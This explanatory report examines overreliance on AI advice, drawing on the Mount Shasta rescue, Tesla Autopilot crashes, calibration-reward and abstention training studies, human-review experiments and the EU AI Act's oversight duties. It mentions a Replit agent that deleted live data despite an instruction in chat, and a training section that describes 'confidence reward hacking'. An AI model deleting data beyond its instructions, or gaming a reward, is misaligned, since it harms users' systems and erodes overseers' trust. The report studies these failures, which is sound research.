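At the end of August 2026, three novice hikers used Google's Gemini to help plan a climb of Mount Shasta, a roughly 14,200-foot volcano in northern California. According to CBS News' *Hikers rescued from California's Mount Shasta*, they left their base camp at 3 a.m. and reached the summit at 7 p.m., seven hours after the recommended turnaround time. They lost the route in the dark on the way down, one of them injured his knee, and they spent the night in a steep canyon. Rangers reached them the next morning.

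The men told a sheriff's deputy that they had relied heavily on Gemini to learn about the route and decide what to pack. The sheriff's office called this "a critical misstep" and said that Gemini had advised them to bring "far less food and water than their group required". The office recommends phoning the local ranger station before a climb, and a call might have corrected Gemini's advice.

The news reports and official statements describe Gemini's advice but don't reproduce the conversation, so it is unclear what the hikers asked, what they told Gemini about their experience, or whether it warned them to turn back by noon.

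The most important uncertainty is whether Gemini or the hikers came up with the eight-hour estimate for the climb. Engadget's *PSA* reports that Gemini gave the hikers this figure. The sheriff's statement mentions their "planned 8 hour ascent" but doesn't give a source for the estimate. The ascent took 16 hours. If the estimate came from Gemini, it was badly wrong for this group. If the hikers supplied it, Gemini's advice on food may have suited the trip they described, and its failure was not questioning the plan.

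Besides Gemini, they used YouTube and a smartphone app, according to FOX Weather's *Novice climbers rescued after AI-planned Mount Shasta ascent goes sideways*, which draws on the US Forest Service's account. They discussed turning back at 11,000 feet. Higher up, one group of climbers advised them to turn around and another encouraged them to continue. The phone they were using for navigation died on the descent. More food and water would have made the night easier but would not have kept them on the route.

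The hikers said afterwards that they had relied too much on AI and too little on their own critical thinking. The lead climbing ranger, Nick Meyers, blamed Gemini less. "It wasn't terrible information," he said in Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026), adding that the men had poor mountain sense and made some bad decisions. He also suggested that AI could make inexperienced hikers a little too confident. Access to AI similarly raised people's confidence in the controlled experiments.

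### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road and be ready to take over. Tesla said this in its manuals, along with the fact that the steering function was meant for controlled-access highways. Drivers could still switch it on elsewhere, and the name "Autopilot" suggested that the system needed less supervision than it did.

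The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. It had reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, mostly because the data were insufficient or Autopilot had not played a part. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least hit less hard. The agency also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to have played a role.

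NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, given how freely they could use it, and that drivers expected more of the system than it could do. Autopilot failed by continuing to operate where it should have handed over or refused to start, not by stating anything false. It needed a stricter limit on where it would work and how long a driver could look away. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings and controls through a software update. NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was enough, partly because crashes had continued.

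Juries have disagreed about who is responsible. In October 2023 a California jury found for Tesla in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami reached a different verdict over a 2019 crash in the Florida Keys. The driver had Autopilot on when he reached for a dropped phone. The car ran through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked vehicle, killing a woman standing beside it and seriously injuring her companion.

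The driver testified that he had expected the car to warn him and brake. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame, because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

The verdict was split because the driver was plainly careless, but the theory of automation predicts that people will pay less attention to a system that usually works. A company that knows this can design for it, which is why NHTSA treated the misuse as foreseeable.

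### From a few cases to a general risk

A case can prove that a kind of harm is possible, as the Replit incident did by showing that an instruction in a chat is not enough to stop an agent from deleting live data. But cases can't show how often such harm happens, because that requires counting uses as well as failures, and such counts are rare.

Mount Shasta has unusually good accident records. The US Forest Service's *Mount Shasta Wilderness Climbing Ranger Report* (2025) estimates that 5,000 to 6,000 people tried to climb the mountain in 2025. There were one search, nine rescues and two deaths that year, in line with averages going back to 1997. Meyers told Jefferson Public Radio that he first saw visitor incidents involving AI in 2026. There had been three by early September, and only the hikers needed a rescue. The other two involved a visitor with a very bad AI-made map and a woman who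 camped in a prohibited area because ChatGPT had told her she could.

Nobody knows how many climbers used AI to plan their trips. Suppose a fifth did, and that it made no difference to their safety. In a year with ten searches and rescues, about two would involve people who had used AI, and a reporter could accurately write that they had planned their climbs with a chatbot. To show that AI made climbing more dangerous, researchers would have to compare the accident rates of similar climbers who did and did not use it.

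It is also unclear whether the hikers would have done better without Gemini. In August 2025 two climbers on the same route, Clear Creek, ran into trouble after making some similar mistakes. The US Forest Service's *2025 Search & Rescue Incident Narratives* (2025) lists unfamiliar terrain, improper clothing and extreme fatigue among the causes. The climbers separated on the way down, and one died. The account doesn't mention AI. Novices were making serious errors on Mount Shasta before they had chatbots to consult, and the people the hikers met on the mountain in 2026 gave them conflicting advice too.

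The same question applies to the other cases. Human developers also delete live databases by mistake, and human drivers also hit parked vehicles. The 467 crashes NHTSA counted don't show whether Autopilot is safer than an unassisted driver, because that comparison also requires the miles driven with and without it on similar roads. The count is also incomplete, because Tesla's records mostly covered crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar device, which are a minority of the crashes police record.

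Researchers have begun to estimate how many people use AI for court filings. *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a study of complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, in four US state courts. In Santa Clara County, California, hardly any of the complaints examined from 2022 showed signs that AI had helped write them, but over a third of those from 2026 did. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* adds that this figure excludes debt collection cases and that nobody previously had a reliable way to measure AI use across the courts.

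Even this measure depends heavily on the method. Depending on its settings, one AI detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints. The Stanford researchers calibrated their detectors on filings from Charlotin's database, where the invented citations left no doubt that someone had used AI. This was sensible, but people who leave invented citations in a filing may use AI differently from those who check its work. The study also covers only complaints in a few courts, while Charlotin collects decisions about all kinds of filings from many countries, so dividing one figure by the other would not give an error rate.

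Charlotin's figure is an incomplete count of failures. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It therefore omits invented citations that nobody noticed and those that an opponent pointed out but the court did not address. It covers the United States especially well because American court records are easier to obtain.

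News coverage also affects which cases are selected. A story about three inexperienced hikers getting lost goes from local to national news if they had consulted Gemini, while hikers who get good advice and come home on time don't make the news. The stories that are published can then be recorded as incident data. The OECD's *AI-Guided Hike Leads to Rescue on Mount Shasta* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, attributes the rescue to overreliance on AI. Its summary, labelled "AI generated", calls the advice inadequate, which is a stronger judgement than Meyers made. A count of such entries would measure press interest in AI as well as harm from it.

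Selection can also hide harm, because well-documented cases tend to come from places where somebody was checking. Invented rulings come to light in court because the opponent has a reason to look for mistakes and the judge can look up every citation. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lease and then gives up a valid claim has no such check, and may never learn that the answer was wrong. The number of documented cases in a field is therefore a poor guide to the number of errors people make there.

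A single case can still justify a change when the harm is serious and the remedy is easy to implement. Before separating the two databases, Replit did not need to know how often its agent deleted live data. A more burdensome measure, such as requiring a person to approve every agent action, needs better evidence about how often the failure happens and whether the remedy prevents it.

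## Trials of remedies

A developer can train a model to report its chances of success honestly, and an organisation can use those reports to decide what a person should check. Neither helps if the person accepts whatever the system produces, so researchers have also tested different ways of presenting AI advice. The law relies heavily on human oversight, but the evidence that it works is mixed.

### A reward for honest confidence

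Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a right answer equally whether the model was sure or guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a probability q that its answer was right, and included that figure in the reward:

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the second term is the Brier score of a single answer. At a stated confidence of 90%, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81.

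Suppose the true chance of being right is p. The average reward is then

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so honest reporting earns the highest average score. If p is 60%, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, stating 90% earns 0.27 and stating 100% earns 0.20. An honest model earns p², which rises with p, so it also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

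This depends on how much weight the reward gives to squared error relative to correctness. If a designer doubled the weight of the squared error, a model that had a 40% chance of being right and said so would average 0.4 − 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = −0.08. It could do better by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating 0% confidence, which scores 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this "confidence reward hacking" in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, and found that it can occur in training on real question sets. They prove that the Brier version is safe as long as the squared error has no more weight than correctness.

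### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of these paragraphs so the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They trained a second version on mathematics, then tested both on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question.

| Training | Test | Right, ordinary reward | Right, new reward | ECE, ordinary reward | ECE, new reward |
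|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Familiar | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Unfamiliar | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Familiar | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Unfamiliar | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The new reward barely reduced accuracy. It roughly halved the calibration error on unfamiliar questions, but confidence on those questions was still off by more than 20 percentage points on average.

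Much of the gain on HotpotQA came from correcting general overconfidence. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but the ordinary model could have scored 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.23 by stating 63% confidence for every answer. The rise in AUROC from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.69 is better evidence of self-knowledge. On mathematics, a separate classifier trained to predict the ordinary model's successes had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the new reward. But that classifier was a second model of the same size, and on unfamiliar questions its AUROC was only 0.55, below the 0.60 of the model trained with the new reward.

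Asking a model to reflect more improved its calibration much less than changing the training reward did. When Damani and colleagues told the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence figure, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis. Including the analysis made its responses more than twice as long.

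In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues used a similar reward to train a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics. Its calibration error on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions it had not trained on, was comparable to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer of the questions correctly. This suggests that some of what a model learns about judging its answers carries over to other subjects.

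*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) found that a model may state different levels of confidence when it reaches the same answer several times. The paper's alternative is to train the model so that its repeated attempts agree when they are right and disagree when they are wrong, and to use that agreement as the measure of confidence.

### What abstention costs

The model that Damani and colleagues trained always answers, so it leaves questions unanswered only if someone applies a cut-off to its confidence. Other methods train the model to abstain. *TruthRL* shows the drawback most clearly, because it reports results for the same models trained with a two-way reward and with a three-way reward, which scores abstaining above a wrong answer. The figures below are averages over four sets of factual questions. In half of the tests, the model also received documents found by a search.

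| Model and setting | Wrong, two-way reward | Wrong, three-way | Right, two-way | Right, three-way | Unanswered, three-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no documents | 63.3% | 20.5% | 36.7% | 31.0% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, documents | 47.7% | 18.8% | 52.2% | 44.4% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no documents | 70.6% | 12.9% | 28.6% | 18.6% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, documents | 50.1% | 14.6% | 47.9% | 37.6% | 47.8% |

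With documents, Llama gave about 29 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and 8 fewer right ones. That is a net benefit unless a right answer does more than three and a half times as much good as a wrong one does harm. Without documents, Qwen gave a third fewer right answers and left more than two thirds of the questions unanswered, which many users would find hard to accept.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports a smaller loss with another method. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, while its accuracy on all questions fell by less than 15% in relative terms. If the original model answered nearly everything, the new one declined to answer about half of the questions.

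Each of these models has learned a single attitude to risk, and developers have found it difficult to train a model that adjusts to the user's. Wu and colleagues first tried stating a different confidence threshold, and the matching penalty for errors, with each training question. The threshold had almost no effect on the model's behavior, and the model abstained too often even when a wrong answer carried no penalty.

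*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to GRPO's rescaling of scores, which can cancel the effect of the penalty's size, as Che and colleagues also pointed out. The rescaling may also explain a result in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026). With wrong answers scored at −1, raising the score for abstaining from −1 to −0.9 abruptly reduced the number of questions the model answered, but raising it further, even to 0, gave no finer control.

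He and colleagues removed the rescaling. They also shrank all the rewards at demanding targets, where large penalties would otherwise dominate training. Because the rewards for right answers and the penalties for wrong ones shrink by the same factor, the point at which answering becomes worthwhile stays the same. Users of the resulting 4-billion-parameter model can request an accuracy level in the prompt. When the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which the model abstained rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%.

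If these averages can be combined, the model went from about 55 right and 26 wrong answers per 100 questions to 41 right and 10 wrong. It therefore lost 14 right answers to avoid 16 wrong ones, a much worse exchange than Llama's. It also missed the 90% target by 9 points. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, accuracy fell below the requested level by an average of 38 points. A user who asked for 90% accuracy on such questions would have had no sign that the model couldn't provide it.

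### When to hand a task to a person

Once a system reports its chance of failure, an organisation can decide which tasks a person should review. Suppose that an undetected failure costs L, that a review costs R, and that the review reliably catches and corrects any failure. If the chance of failure is f, skipping the review costs f × L on average, and reviewing costs R. Review is therefore worthwhile when

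f > R/L

With R = 5 and L = 100, staff should review every task with more than a 5% chance of failure. If reviewers catch only a share c of failures, the threshold rises to R/(c × L), or about 8% at a catch rate of 60%.

Now suppose the system reports a 1% chance of failure on each of 1,000 tasks, but the true chance is 20%. Staff following the rule review nothing, and about 200 failures get through at a cost of 20,000. Reviewing every task would have cost 5,000, so the organisation pays four times as much as it needed to, even though the rule is sound.

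Reviewing a random sample of 50 tasks would reveal this mistake. The review costs 250 and should find about ten failures, whereas a system with a true failure rate of 1% would usually produce one or none. Staff could then correct the reported failure rate to 20%, which would lead them to review everything. To save more, they need a system that can distinguish its failures from its successes. If it could pick out 300 tasks that contained 190 of the 200 failures, staff would spend 1,500 reviewing those and lose 1,000 on the ten failures they missed, for a total of 2,500.

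### Whether models follow the rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same rule and prove that a constant bias in a system's estimates, in either direction, makes its decisions worse. An overconfident system acts when it should ask, and an underconfident one wastes people's time by asking unnecessarily. They then tested eight models on decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan or a hotel guest would cancel. After each prediction, the model could act on it or pass the case to a person.

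The models' default caution varied widely. GPT-5-mini passed half of its cases on for review when its predictions were about 53% accurate, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, did so when its predictions were about 91% accurate. Neither size nor family predicted how cautious a model would be, so a company that changed models could unintentionally change its review policy.

The models' self-assessment was also unreliable. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated overall, with an implied estimate of 80% accuracy against a true 78%, but large errors cancelled out in the average. It underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on some loan cases and overestimated it by as much as 27 on some decisions about toxic comments.

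DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told models that a wrong decision was four times as bad as asking a person, which means a model should act only when its chance of being right is above 75%. With this information and more time to reason, GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and asking in 87.1% of cases, up from 64.7%, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 78.8%, up from 62.0%. Training Qwen on worked examples of the calculation raised its score to 100%, even on a kind of decision that the training had left out.

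In those tests, though, the prompt told the model how accurate a simple prediction rule had been on similar cases, so it only had to compare two costs. Without this information, the trained model made up accuracy figures and its score fell to about 84%. Teaching a model to compare the costs is easy, but it still needs a sound estimate of accuracy. Past results or closer inspection can sometimes supply one. For example, telling coding agents to look for bugs made them less overconfident about finished patches.

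An agent can also reduce its chance of failure by asking questions before it makes a mistake. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) trained agents by rewarding them for asking a person about gaps in their instructions that they could not resolve themselves. The agents became better at choosing when to ask and completed more tasks. Agents trained only on database queries also asked better questions in software repair, and vice versa. These results are encouraging, but errors in an agent's own reasoning are harder for it to notice than a missing instruction.

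### Making people think before they accept advice

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing" designs meant to prevent overreliance on AI. One made people commit to their own answer before they saw the AI's, one made them wait for its advice, and one made them ask for it. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI gave advice with an explanation and was right 75% of the time. The results combine the three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another.

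| Choosing the ingredient | No AI | Advice with explanation | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by a quarter, but people who used them still did much worse on these questions than people without AI. On the full task, which included choosing the substitute, the share who followed wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

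The designs also seem to have made people reject more good advice. People did 19 points better when the AI was wrong, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, so they must have done worse when it was right. The averages imply that their accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%, though these figures are rough because the published averages are statistically adjusted. If the AI had been right more than 75% of the time, forcing people to think would probably have lowered their overall accuracy.

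Participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex than plain advice. They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, but these two differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs with AI, people who liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction could easily end up with one that encouraged overreliance.

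On the full task, only people who enjoy effortful thinking did significantly better with forcing when the AI was wrong. Paying people for accuracy is another way to encourage effort. Marcoccia and colleagues found that it reduced reliance on wrong advice but didn't restore people's willingness to say "I don't know".

### Doubt in the AI's own words

A statement of uncertainty takes less of the user's time than a forced pause. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them consult any source. Some also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. When half of its answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically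 significant.

The researchers added the expressions of doubt at random, so these phrases couldn't have shown people which answers were wrong. They probably helped by making people more careful in general, which is useful when half of the answers are wrong.

The same general caution could do harm with a more accurate system. On yes-or-no questions, someone who rejected ten answers at random from this AI would on average correct five errors and introduce five. If the AI were right 95% of the time, they would introduce nine or ten errors and correct at most one. Warnings on a reliable system therefore have to appear mainly on wrong answers.

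### Confidence labels

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested three indicators (labels, percentages and source information) with 5,151 people, who saw chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The indicators had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw. The experiment measured opinions of the answers, so it doesn't show whether the indicators would change how people act.

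The researchers interviewed eight users and found that they interpreted such labels differently, which may be one reason the labels don't work well. Some took "85% confidence" to mean an 85% chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant 85% of the answer was accurate, or 85% of it came from the cited source. One believed high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Even a perfectly calibrated figure could have led her to check less than it warranted.

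Warnings can also lead people to reject correct answers. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also had this effect. Trials that report only how often people followed wrong advice will not show it.

### When the AI sometimes stays silent

An AI that abstains changes how people treat the advice it does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always advised or sometimes abstained. The advice was always sound, so rejecting it was a mistake. Participants never learned which decisions were right.

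People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the AI's advice when it sometimes declined to give a recommendation. They also found the work less mentally demanding, probably because they had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own opinion. People who thought they knew little tended to accept less, so abstention may make advice less persuasive to the people who need it most.

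The AI withheld advice at random, not when it was unsure. This let the researchers separate the effect of withholding advice from the effect of better advice, but a real system would abstain mainly on difficult questions. Novices would then lose help on the questions they were least able to answer alone, though they would also avoid the advice most likely to be wrong. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

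### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes accuracy and oversight duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or form part of a medical device. These duties don't cover most everyday questions to a general chatbot.

Under Articles 13 and 15 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must state in the instructions for use the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary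 competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Kim and colleagues read the draft of Article 14 as requiring developers to create and evaluate ways of preventing overreliance. The final wording is narrower. It requires that overseers be able to be aware of automation bias, but it doesn't limit how many wrong recommendations they may accept or explicitly require anyone to measure how many they do accept.

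### Whether oversight works as the law assumes

These duties don't apply yet, so nobody can study their effect, but experiments have tested some of the assumptions behind them. Hiring is one of the Act's high-risk uses, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters had the skill and authority to reject an algorithm's recommendations. Those with the better algorithm still paid less attention and made worse decisions. In the trial of forcing designs, people were free to disregard the AI and the interface encouraged them to think, yet they followed nearly half of its wrong suggestions about ingredients.

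Overseers can also fail by ignoring the system. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a field study of radiologists who used AI tools in three hospital departments. In two of them, the radiologists found it so demanding to reconcile the AI's findings with their own that they stopped using the AI's in their final judgements. Their patients therefore gained nothing from the AI.

The duty to declare accuracy helps a buyer choose between products, but an overseer can't tell from an average which recommendations to doubt. A hiring system that is 90% accurate overall could be 98% accurate for common careers and 60% for unusual ones. The duty to describe foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy could reveal this difference, if the provider has tested for it. Planting errors to see whether staff catch them would measure an employer's oversight more directly than training records would.

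The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a list of wanted people. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Suppose each would accept 48% of false matches, the rate at which people using the forcing designs followed wrong advice. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept 0.48 × 0.48, or about 23%, of false matches. But because both would see the same two faces and the same suggestion from the system, the figure would probably be between 23% and 48%.
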